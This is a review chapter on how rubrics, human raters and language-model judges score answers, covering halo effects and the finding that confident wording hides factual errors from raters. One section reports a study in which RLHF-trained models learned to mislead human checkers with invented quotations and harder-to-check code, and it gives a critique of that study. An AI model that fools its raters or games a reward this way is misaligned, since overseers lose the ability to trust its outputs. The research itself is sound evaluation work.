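For the second column of figures, researchers fitted a formula to each judge's own past predictions and used it in place of the judge. In all five tasks, the formulas did better on average than the judges they imitated. One explanation is that they applied the judges' policies more consistently than the judges did. But formulas with random weights, with only the signs fixed in advance, did about as well or better in four of the five tasks. The judges therefore knew which facts mattered and in which direction, but their weights contained little special expertise.

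The weights matter so little because sums that weight the same variables differently can still be highly correlated. If X and Y are unrelated and have the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at .80. The correlation is even higher when X and Y are positively correlated.

Dawes also derives the validity of an equally weighted sum. For M standardized predictors with validities r_i and an average correlation of r̄ with one another, it is

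$$R = \frac{\sum_i r_i}{\sqrt{M + M(M-1)\,\bar r}}$$

The formula can be used to estimate how much the halo effect would lower validity in the essay study by Lai and colleagues. Suppose that each of four traits has a validity of .30. When separate raters scored the traits, the traits correlated .54, which would give their sum a validity of .37. When one rater scored everything, they correlated .67, which would lower the validity to .35. This small loss assumes that halo doesn't change the individual validities. Four uncorrelated traits would reach .60, so the overlap between the traits themselves lowers validity far more than halo does.

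Some of the research Dawes reviewed is less one-sided. In a 1976 study by Libby, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right 74 percent of the time on average, slightly better than the formulas fitted to their own judgments (72 percent). A reanalysis with rescaled figures reversed the result. Dawes notes that using a single ratio, assets to liabilities, would have given 80 percent accuracy.

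### How much the formula adds in hiring

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. In each study, experts and a formula predicted the same outcome, and the experts had all the information the formula used, often with more besides.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
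|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| Grade point average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

The gap for job performance is large, but some of it may come from how the formulas were built. Many were regressions, whose weights partly fit chance patterns in their samples. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this, and under their strictest correction the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes but never reversed. Equal weights avoid the problem because they aren't fitted to data. In all five job performance samples with equal weights, the formula predicted better than the experts, by .07 to .12. The simple averages were .33 for the formula and .23 for the experts. That gap is smaller than the full .16 but still substantial, and it is probably closer to what an employer without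 much data could expect.

Job performance was measured mostly by supervisors' ratings. A candidate with an impressive manner could win over the assessors and later the supervisor, which should have helped the experts' predictions, but they were still less accurate.

Experts seem to lose accuracy by using the same information inconsistently. An assessor might give work history great weight for one candidate and little for the next. Kuncel and colleagues cite an earlier review in which judges' insight typically added little or nothing to a good linear formula, which suggests that such changes in weight are not usually justified. In one clear exception from their own collection of studies, faculty ratings of 38 students correlated .74 with a later academic outcome, against .54 for the formula.

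### What splitting does by itself

None of this shows that splitting a judgment into parts helps. The experts who lost to formulas usually had separate test scores and ratings in front of them, so their judgment was already split. Structured interviews come closer to testing this, but they also tend to standardize the questions.

Even in the 2000s, few studies had directly compared separate ratings with overall ones. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) reports that the US National Institutes of Health refused to use separate ratings for grant proposals because nobody had compared the two methods on scientific material. Arkes and his colleagues designed two studies of conference presentations to fill that gap. The institutes' objection was reasonable, because hiring studies rely on a later outcome, such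 as job performance, and the quality of a proposal has no equally obvious outcome. People may also resist the method, as Kahneman's interviewers did. *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) examines people's preferences as well as the method's advantages.

Splitting can also fail to improve the overall judgment even when the parts are good. Dawes describes a 1972 study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then often fatal. The doctors coded a set of features and then rated the overall severity. All the patients later died, and the severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long they survived. Some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. The features that the same doctors had coded did predict survival once a regression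 combined them.

*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) found a milder version of this in a language-model judge. The judge read 1,255 records of AI agents at work, scored each on five dimensions, and gave an overall mark from 0 to 100 in the same response. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case from the better group scores higher than one from the worse group, where .5 is chance. The overall mark had an AUC of .705, compared with .728 for the plain average of the five scores. One dimension, specificity, reached .753 alone, but choosing the best of five after seeing the results inflates that figure.

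In the army interview, by contrast, the closing rating was as good as the average. Perhaps the interviewers had noticed things about the recruits that the six traits didn't cover, whereas Einhorn's doctors had already coded most of what they could see. This is a guess, and it is hard to test without coefficients from the army.

Splitting a judgment into parts also helps when people disagree about values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and the public argument mixed up what a bullet should do with what particular bullets did. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers to name the qualities that mattered: the power to stop someone from shooting back, the risk of serious injury, and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet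 that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them seriously, and the city adopted it. People would have missed that option if they had given only an overall preference.

### Jam and expert intuition

The best-known evidence against analyzing a judgment is a jam-tasting experiment by Wilson and Schooler (1991). The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes the set-up, in which people tasted and rated five jams, and half of them were asked to write down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam before rating it. The ratings of those who wrote down reasons agreed less with experts' ratings. They had apparently talked themselves into liking jams for qualities that were easy to put into words.

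This is a danger for anyone who writes a rubric, because features that are easy to name are not always the ones that matter. But the tasters had to invent their own reasons on the spot, for something they may never have analyzed before, whereas Kahneman's interviewers worked from traits chosen in advance. Taste is also an awkward test of accuracy, since a person who disagrees with an expert about jam isn't necessarily wrong.

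Related claims for intuition have not held up well. One much-cited study reported that experts predicted soccer results better after a period of unconscious thinking, but *Predicting soccer matches* (González-Vallejo and Phillips, 2010) found the evidence "tenuous" on both theoretical and statistical grounds. In *Intuitive judgments of strangers are more popular but not more accurate*, 380 users of a quiz app made 21,739 judgments of people they had seen in short videos. They preferred to judge intuitively, but were equally accurate when they deliberated. This result doesn't support splitting judgments into parts either, because deliberating about a stranger is not the same as scoring them on fixed criteria.

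A more serious argument is that experts perceive patterns that no list contains. *intuitions about intuition* notes that the psychological literature has many examples of striking accuracy that researchers attribute to intuition. Dawes accepts part of this. He points out that a chess grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones to look at. In his view, this skill lies in seeing what is on the board, and a formula can't replace it and can only take over the adding.

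The army's final score included the interviewer's closing impression as one more component with a fixed weight, so a pattern that nobody had listed could still raise a recruit's score without outweighing all the other components. This would be a sensible design for a rubric too, if the overall impression were hard to manipulate.

### Candidates do not train on the form

The people in these studies had little chance to manipulate their scores. A recruit presumably sat the interview once. Job applicants prepare, and some pay for coaching, but most get only a few attempts and hear only yes or no. Companies are somewhat more exposed to manipulation. Under MAP, the team that wants a deal may also write the chapters and propose the ratings, and over several deals it could learn what the board accepts. A policy in training, by contrast, is adjusted to raise its score and can learn from the scores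 of many thousands of answers.

Dawes states that simple sums work only when a higher value on each predictor goes with a better outcome, whatever the values of the others. Kuncel and colleagues argue that linear formulas remain accurate when circumstances change unless a predictor's relationship with the outcome reverses, and they say that nobody has observed such a reversal in the hiring literature. However, in the traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues describe, optimization reversed such a relationship, so that higher average speeds went with longer commutes.

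Dawes suggests that success in an academic career depends on intelligence, past accomplishments and the "ability to snow one's colleagues", meaning to impress them with talk, and that an admissions committee could measure the last of these from letters of recommendation. Adding the letters to the test scores and grades makes sense for ordinary applicants, but the total would be vulnerable to an applicant who could revise the letters ten thousand times and see the new total each time. That applicant would soon have perfect letters. If every applicant did this, the letters would no longer help predict who succeeds, but an equally weighted formula would still give them a third of the weight.

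## Confident wording and the human check for factual errors

Language models can write a confident sentence about anything, true or false, so tone is the kind of influence that a narrower question ought to keep out of a score. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether it does. This early study used models that are now long out of date, such as Falcon 40B, MPT 30B and Llama 2 13B. The models' error rates don't carry over to current systems, but the findings about raters are more applicable today because the raters were people.

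### Ten yes-or-no questions

The researchers collected 900 responses to requests to summarize a news article, describe a product, or explain how to do something. One group of crowdworkers answered yes or no to each item on a checklist of ten errors. The list covered harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting as if the chatbot were a person, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual errors, misrepresentation of the request, and self-contradiction. Another group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, using their own standards.

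Hosking and colleagues then tried to predict the overall scores from the errors:

$$\text{score} \approx b - \sum_j w_j e_j$$

Here e_j is 1 if the checklist group found error j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the number of points deducted for that error. The weights come from Lasso regression, which penalizes both inaccurate predictions and large weights, so an error that adds little to the prediction gets a weight of exactly zero.

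Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusals counted against a response the most, and factual errors and misrepresentations of the request counted much less. The other four types were rare, which may be the only reason they dropped out. But rarity doesn't explain the low weight of factual errors, because the checklist group found them in about 6 percent of responses and found refusals in only about 2 percent.

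The obvious explanation is that people who give an overall score mind a false statement less than a refusal, or don't notice it. Random mistakes in the checklist answers could also cause some of the effect. Such mistakes pull a predictor's weight toward zero, and raters agreed less about factual errors (.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (.94).

### Answers to the wrong request

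To see whether raters were paying attention, the researchers included pairs in which one response answered a different request. Raters gave the mismatched response the lower score more than 97 percent of the time. They also marked it down for irrelevance.

Raters found more factual errors and self-contradictions in responses paired with the wrong request, such as a gin recipe under a question about bicycle tires. They did not find more repetition, refusals or formatting errors. The mismatch doesn't make a response less accurate, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request.

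Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a bad first impression and then expected to find errors. This would be a halo effect, like the one that planted spelling mistakes had on trainee teachers' marks for argument. Some raters may also have marked factual errors because they judged the response against the request, despite the instructions. For example, a description of a kettle is false if the reader takes it to describe the lamp in the request. This explains the extra self-contradictions less well, since they depend only on the response.

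### Hidden instructions to sound sure

In the next experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions about style. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain. Two more were to use simple language and to use complex language, and some responses were written without any style instruction. Crowdworkers rated 1,500 responses. As before, one group gave overall scores and another checked for errors, while a third group rated how assertive and complex the text was.

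An instruction about tone could also change how accurate a response is, so the authors checked 300 examples for each error type themselves and used their verdicts to estimate the true error rates. They left out refusals, which the cautious instruction had raised from 3.5 to 24 percent. The table gives the percentage of responses with a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors | Crowdworkers' rate ÷ authors' rate |
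|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 0.21 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 0.09 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 0.20 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 0.24 |

The crowdworkers missed factual errors whatever the tone, but they missed a much larger share in assertive text. They found errors at more than half the authors' rate in cautious text, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive text. Misrepresentations of the request followed the same pattern. Crowdworkers found them in 8.5 percent of cautious responses and 2.6 percent of assertive ones, while the authors found them in 14.6 and 19.3 percent, respectively.

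Crowdworkers passed 97.8 percent of assertive responses and 92.9 percent of cautious ones on the factuality criterion, while the authors passed 75.4 and 87.5 percent. Nobody trained a model on these labels, but a policy rewarded based on the crowdworkers' factuality judgments alone would learn to sound more certain and might well become less accurate.

Rewarding overall scores would also encourage assertive wording. The scores had a correlation of .68 with assertiveness, although a response may also sound assertive because it is good. Llama 2, which was trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, was more assertive than the other models at a given level of quality. Hosking and colleagues offer this as preliminary evidence that such training raises assertiveness more than quality, but it is only suggestive because the models differed in other ways too.

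The authors were imperfect experts because they had written the style instructions, expected tone to matter, and almost certainly noticed which tone they were reading. They concede that their verdicts are not strictly unbiased. Their percentages are also based on small counts, apparently 14 errors in 57 assertive responses and 6 in 48 cautious ones, and chance could produce that difference. Even careful checkers disagree on some claims. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), two authors with web access judged the same 109 claims from English biographies and agreed on 88.1 percent.

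The true error rate for each tone is uncertain, but the evidence of bias in the crowdworkers' ratings doesn't depend much on it. The crowdworkers reported factual errors about three times as often in cautious text as in assertive text. For those reports to be accurate, the cautious text would have to contain about three times as many errors, but the authors found half as many.

### What the separate question still achieves

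Separate criteria can still help despite these results. Factual errors barely affect overall scores, but a developer who also collects a factuality score can give accuracy more weight. The developer can also compare raters' factuality verdicts with an expert's, which is how Hosking and colleagues discovered the bias. In addition, tone had no significant effect on crowdworkers' verdicts about relevance, format or self-contradiction.

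The results cast doubt on the idea that naming a criterion is enough. The crowdworkers' instructions asked them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of responses, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so the median worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read the request, sometimes a whole news article, then read two responses and answer every question about both, so most of them probably looked up very little.

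Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared one overall judgment with separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. They had the model GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, with or without planted errors and at about 50 or 100 words, and edited the answers where necessary. Crowdworkers, 20 people with master's degrees whom the paper calls experts, and GPT-4 itself then chose between answers in pairs. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two answers have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B, counting a tie as half a win, is

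$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A short, correct answer should beat a long one with about three minor factual errors when the question is which is more accurate.

| Raters | Judgment | Short and correct | Long with minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Overall | 970 | 1032 |
| Crowdworkers | Accuracy | 963 | 1036 |
| Experts | Overall | 1029 | 1024 |
| Experts | Accuracy | 1040 | 1044 |
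| GPT-4 | Overall | 1096 | 1206 |
| GPT-4 | Accuracy | 1158 | 993 |

Splitting the judgment into separate questions reversed GPT-4's preference, raising the short, correct answer's expected score against the long one from about 35 percent to about 72 percent. The crowdworkers still preferred the longer answer, even when asked about accuracy. They also rated short answers with major errors (955) almost as high as short, correct ones (963), although those errors included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress. The experts recognized major errors much better, but a separate accuracy question made little difference to their view of minor errors, which were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so small differences in their ratings mean little.

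### Why a criterion needs a check

A simple model helps to explain these results. Suppose that a rater properly checks a false statement with probability q, and that a proper check always reveals the error. Otherwise the rater goes by impression and accepts the statement with probability a, which depends on its tone. The chance of accepting a false statement is then (1 − q)a, and a change from cautious to confident wording raises it by

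$$(1-q)\,(a_{\text{confident}} - a_{\text{cautious}})$$

If a rater catches every falsehood they check, but accepts 95 percent of unchecked falsehoods when the wording is confident and 60 percent when it is cautious, then a rater who checks one statement in ten will accept 86 percent of confident falsehoods and 54 percent of cautious ones. Checking nine in ten lowers those figures to 9.5 and 6 percent. A narrower question reduces the effect of tone only if it makes raters check more. Otherwise, they answer it from the same impression they would have used for the broad question. More raters won't help either, since they all read the same confident wording.

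Some criteria are much easier to check than others. In the example about boiling water, a rater can check "says that water comes to the boil sooner at altitude" just by reading the answer, because the rubric's writer has already looked up the fact. With "Avoids false claims about boiling", the rater has to look up the facts. Writing facts into the criteria therefore makes ratings less susceptible to confident wording, but only for facts that the rubric's writer thought of.

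Raters sometimes miss errors even when the evidence is on the screen. They don't need to look anything up to notice repetition, yet Hosking and colleagues found it in 10.5 percent of assertive responses, while their crowdworkers found it in 1.2 percent. These samples are also small, but they suggest that q depends on effort as well as on access.

People can resist persuasive cues very well when a check takes almost no effort. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three computer science graduates compared pairs of answers that were identical except for an added marker, such as an appeal to authority or popularity. They rated 250 pairs for each of four kinds of marker on factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality, and their average ratings stayed close to "equivalent" throughout. They could see that the content was the same, whereas a rater who reads a single confident answer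 has no neutral version to compare it with.

### Training against a human check

During training, a policy can learn to make false statements more convincing and checking harder. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report both effects in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. They then asked 35 people with experience in reading and question answering, and 10 students with programming experience, whether the models' outputs were correct. The table shows the percentage of wrong outputs that people accepted.

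| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, model of people's verdicts on answers | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Passages, model of general preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The outputs became hardly any more accurate. Wen and colleagues note that they did not test fine-grained feedback, so the experiment doesn't compare a rubric with an overall score. But its raters judged only correctness, which is already a narrow question.

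The raters who checked answers against a passage had three minutes, too little to read most passages in full, as they averaged about 5,000 tokens. The trained model gave these raters invented quotations and statistics that supported its wrong answers. The student programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. After training, the wrong programs were more tangled and had fewer separate functions, so the students relied more on tests, and some wrong programs passed every test they wrote. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training than on those written before it (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

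Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later criticized the training set-up seriously in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code for the passage task and found that the reward model never received the passage and the policy received only the beginning, which in roughly 87 percent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they gave both models the full text, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. With the newer model but the old truncation, accuracy stayed near chance.

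Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or the other two training set-ups. They report that the original team regards the reward model's limited information as part of the design, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training on human feedback makes models misleading, but it fits the argument about checking fairly well. Without access to the passage, the reward model can only reward answers that sound right, and the policy can only learn to produce them. Accuracy improved once both could use the evidence.

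### Raters with sources

More recent experiments have given people sources or evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. When the AI gave only an answer, people agreed with 78.2 percent of its wrong answers. Adding an explanation raised this to 82.8 percent, while adding links to sources instead of an explanation lowered it to 68.2 percent.

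The links would probably have helped more if people had opened them, but 189 of the 308 never did. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who didn't and 19.5 percent when there were no links. Some of this difference may be because careful people are more likely to click. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, links also raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, so even an unopened source can apparently make people more confident, much as a confident tone can.

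*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of evidence and argument separately, in a task closer to professional rating. Raters used web search to judge single sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and were right on 69.3 percent of a set of 280 hard ones. Accuracy rose to 73.3 percent among raters who also saw an AI fact-checker's search results and quotations from web pages, but not its reasoning or verdict, even though the fact-checker's own verdicts on these sentences were right only about 60 percent of the time. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict as well did better on sentences it had judged correctly and worse on the others, with no significant gain overall.

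This fits the model of checking, since a quotation helps a rater check and an argument mostly changes the rater's impression. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) found a similar result in a much smaller test with four raters and 20 claims. Accurate background on the media outlets behind the evidence improved the raters' verdicts, but background written by an AI misled them.

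The benefit of evidence in the Gemini experiments did not last. With practice, raters from the same pool improved their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. By then, the quotations made no significant difference on the hard sentences, and the fact-checker's full output made raters less accurate than they were alone.

Even expert raters need evidence to check facts. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. The researchers had hidden 143 test claims in the material, 120 of them with planted errors. The specialists judged only 60.8 percent of the test claims correctly. Even if they got every sound claim wrong, they misjudged at least 33 of the claims with planted errors.

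AI agents then challenged the specialists' verdicts and had to give evidence for each challenge. The specialists accepted a challenge only if its evidence was stronger than the reasons already on file. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy reached 90.9 percent. Huang and colleagues report that when the specialists had been right and the agent was wrong, the specialists kept their verdict about 83 percent of the time, so they weren't simply giving in. No comparison group rechecked its verdicts three times without an agent, so some of the improvement may come from rereading.

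Asking for evidence can also give raters a new superficial feature to reward. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a work on crowdsourced fact-checking, cites research in which people who had to justify their judgments were less prone to some biases, but warns that asking for evidence may itself introduce bias. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to reduce their several criteria to simpler impressions, and they favored dense answers with many references whether or not the references were credible. A rater can check "cites sources" by counting references, and a policy can satisfy it with references that nobody reads. Checking that "the cited page supports the claim" takes longer because the rater has to read the page.

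## Whether language-model judges score criteria independently

People could not apply a twenty-item rubric to every answer a policy writes during training, so most rubric rewards come from language-model judges. A judge scores all twenty items in seconds, but the scores may all depend on one impression of the answer, much as the trainee teachers' marks for argument depended partly on spelling.

### Planted errors in summaries

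Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested this by damaging 1,000 short texts, such as summaries of news articles, in 18 ways. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and damaged versions on eleven criteria, one at a time. For a sample, human annotators checked which criteria each kind of damage should affect. The table shows how many points the average score fell after two kinds of damage.

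| Criterion | Misspelled words | A statement that contradicts the source |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| Fluency | 3.27 | 2.80 |
| Simplicity | 1.30 | 2.54 |
| Coherence | 1.16 | 2.91 |
| Non-contradiction | 1.22 | 3.68 |

Replacing a sentence in a summary with an equally grammatical but false one lowered the grammar score by 2.78 points. More detailed definitions of the criteria made almost no difference, and telling the judge to consider only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. GPT-4 was better than the other model at noticing damage relevant to the criterion but worse at ignoring irrelevant damage. Both models are long obsolete, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current judges. But the experiment shows that halo can occur even when a judge scores one criterion at a time, because it still reads the whole text.

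*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of a criterion while leaving the replies unchanged, using 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with doctors' criteria for a good reply. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8 percent of one model's replies and 32.2 percent of another's. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, since a reply that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin", but this probably doesn't explain most of them.

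In Feuer, Tseng and colleagues' *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), most criterion scores on a popular chatbot benchmark correlated above .93 with each other. If four scores all correlate at .93, their average correlates at about .97 with each of them, so a developer who asks for four criteria gets little more information than one score would provide. High correlations don't prove a halo effect, though, since Lai and colleagues could barely distinguish organization from voice even when different people scored them.

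Feuer and colleagues also measured how well a judge's criterion scores predict its own overall verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes this measure as the share of variation in the verdicts that a regression on the criterion scores explains. It ranged from .10 to .74 across judges. For the judge at .10, the overall verdict was mostly noise or depended on something outside the rubric. A reward computed by formula avoids this problem because it never uses the overall verdict.

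### An audit of twelve judges

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, audited language models with the statistical methods that testing organizations use on human examiners, and fixed the hypotheses before collecting the data. Twelve models from four providers, none now among the newest, scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, giving up to 200 points on each of five competencies. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays by American students.

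To measure halo, Sunkavalli fitted a model that predicts each score mainly from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. If the model predicts 120 points on all five competencies for an essay and a judge gives 160 on each, the judge's residuals (actual score minus predicted score) are all +40. The measure of halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different competencies, which is higher when the residuals tend to rise and fall together across many essays.

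The judges averaged .26 on this measure, with a range of .15 to .49. Sunkavalli compared them with trained human raters who had scored separate traits on two sets of the English essays. The human raters scored between .00 and .07 on one set and .26 on the other, so the judges seemed to show at least as much halo as the human raters. But the judges' figures came from Portuguese essays and a different rubric.

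Sunkavalli therefore had eleven judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and the result reversed.

| English essays | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .07 to .36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .27 to .58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters on either set. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the second comparison was not in the original plan and might not have been run if the first had given the opposite result.

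The human raters' halo rose from .00–.26 in the first analysis to .36–.59 in the second, although their scores had not changed. This is probably because the second analysis estimated each essay's quality from the scores of eleven models and only two people. A person who rated an essay higher than the models did would get positive residuals on every trait, which counts as halo even if that person judged each trait carefully.

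The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from the judges' low figures. If a confident opening paragraph raises every judge's scores on every trait, the model counts the increase as essay quality rather than halo. The audit therefore measures only the impressions that differ between judges, but a policy could exploit shared impressions just as well.

### One call for each criterion

A language model that scores five criteria in one response writes the scores one after another, so each score can depend on the earlier ones. Scoring each criterion in a separate call removes that influence. Sunkavalli tried this with six of the cheaper judges on 125 Portuguese essays. Halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from .31 to .16.

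As Pulakos found with human raters, reducing halo doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the accuracy of three recent, inexpensive judges against human labels from seven public benchmarks. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each gave about 5,000 verdicts on essays, dialogues and answers to questions, first with one criterion per call and then with the whole rubric at once.

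| | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy with the whole rubric, all material (points) | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| The same without one set of learner essays (points) | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Verdicts that differed between the two methods | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differed when the same whole-rubric call was repeated on a sample | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |

Without the learner essays, none of the three changes in accuracy is distinguishable from zero. A large share of the changed verdicts is probably random variation, since many verdicts also changed when the same call was repeated.

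The learner essays come from the ELLIPSE collection, in which raters score six traits on five levels. Giving the judges the whole rubric raised Luna's accuracy on these essays from 14 to 20 percent and Gemini's from 30 to 36 percent. Only these differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But both judges scored the essays far too low, and the whole rubric raised their scores somewhat, which probably accounts for part of the gain. Luna's accuracy on one trait, cohesion, fell from 45 to 33 percent. Human raters matched their colleagues' average about 51 percent of the time.

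Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, also found judges weak on these essays. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human scores, the best of the five models they tested reached .32 on the ELLIPSE traits and .60 when it gave other essays a single overall mark. The difference could be due to the essays, but it doesn't support the idea that narrower questions make a judge more accurate.

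In other research too, the wording of the request affects judges' leniency more than their accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models judge whether answers were correct. Design choices rarely changed the judges' accuracy, but detailed instructions lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges chose the better answer, or a tie, on each of five criteria. Using a separate call for each criterion, rather than judging the criteria together, lowered agreement with human verdicts by 0.2 points on a 100-point measure. When the judges had to write a reason before each verdict, separate calls lowered agreement by 3.0 points, with a drop for all twelve judges.

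Separate calls are therefore useful mainly because they keep the scores independent, which matters if a developer wants to weight the criteria differently or find out which one a policy fails. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges needed 4.9 times as many calls to score the criteria separately, but the total cost was only 1.2 to 1.8 times as high.

### Why repeating a call does not make it right

A developer can also call the same judge several times and average the scores. This works against random variation, but Sunkavalli's audit shows how little of a judge's error is random. The variance in the Portuguese essay scores, apart from differences between the essays and their topics, has these sources:

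| Source | Variance | Does averaging repeated calls reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is generally harsh or lenient | 4,048 | No |
| The judge is harsh or lenient on a particular topic | 245 | No |
| The judge reacts differently from the others to a particular essay | 3,471 | No |
| The same judge gives a different score next time | 1,877 | Yes |

With one call, a judge's total typically differs from the panel's average by about 98 points out of 1,000 (the square root of the sum). Averaging three calls reduces the difference to 92, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it only to 88. Nine of the twelve judges were already highly consistent after a single call. But on three of the four sets of English essays, the best judge's average over three calls was further from the human scores than two trained raters were from each other.

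Human scores help more than repetition. When Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to correct each judge's general harshness or leniency, the average error fell from 191 to 160 points.

A judge's general harshness matters less in training than in an exam. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so if a judge takes 50 points off every answer, the update stays the same. A judge's peculiar reactions to particular texts don't cancel, so a policy can exploit them.

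Consistency can even make a judge look better than it is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes two judges in commercial use whose repeated verdicts correlated above .95. The order of the answers strongly influenced both judges, but their verdicts stayed consistent because each judge repeated the same mistake.

### Panels of judges

Using several different judges would help if they made different mistakes. Suppose three judges each get 20 percent of yes-or-no criteria wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 10.4 percent of the time. If half of each judge's errors fall on criteria that all three get wrong, the vote is wrong about 13 percent of the time. Adding more judges with the same weakness cannot bring that error rate below 10 percent.

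Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges from different companies share many errors. Besides the three language models, they tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of seven datasets with graded criteria, 84 in all, and checked the three language models' answers to the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0 percent of cases. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50.3 percent, which is how often they gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and correct label. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent. More expensive language models repeated Jev's errors almost as often.

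Some of these errors may instead be cases where the judges sided with a reasonable minority of human raters. Of the 72 errors that came from material with several human raters, 62 were in cases where the raters had disagreed. The other ten had unanimous human labels, so rater disagreement cannot explain why judges repeated errors there.

Panels of judges offered little improvement over single judges. Rao and Callison-Burch took the median verdict of several judges and never found it significantly more accurate than the best single judge. In Mikhailov and colleagues' test, a majority vote of the five best judges scored 48.9, while the best judge alone scored 49.4. Those five judges agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

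A panel of judges from different developers reduces biases peculiar to one developer's models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that every model family it tested received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own family's judge than from the others. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that such favoritism persists under explicit criteria on HealthBench, although it was comparatively weak for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. Developers should therefore avoid judging a model only with closely related models. But agreement among judges from several companies is weak evidence that a verdict is right, especially when there are no human labels for comparison.

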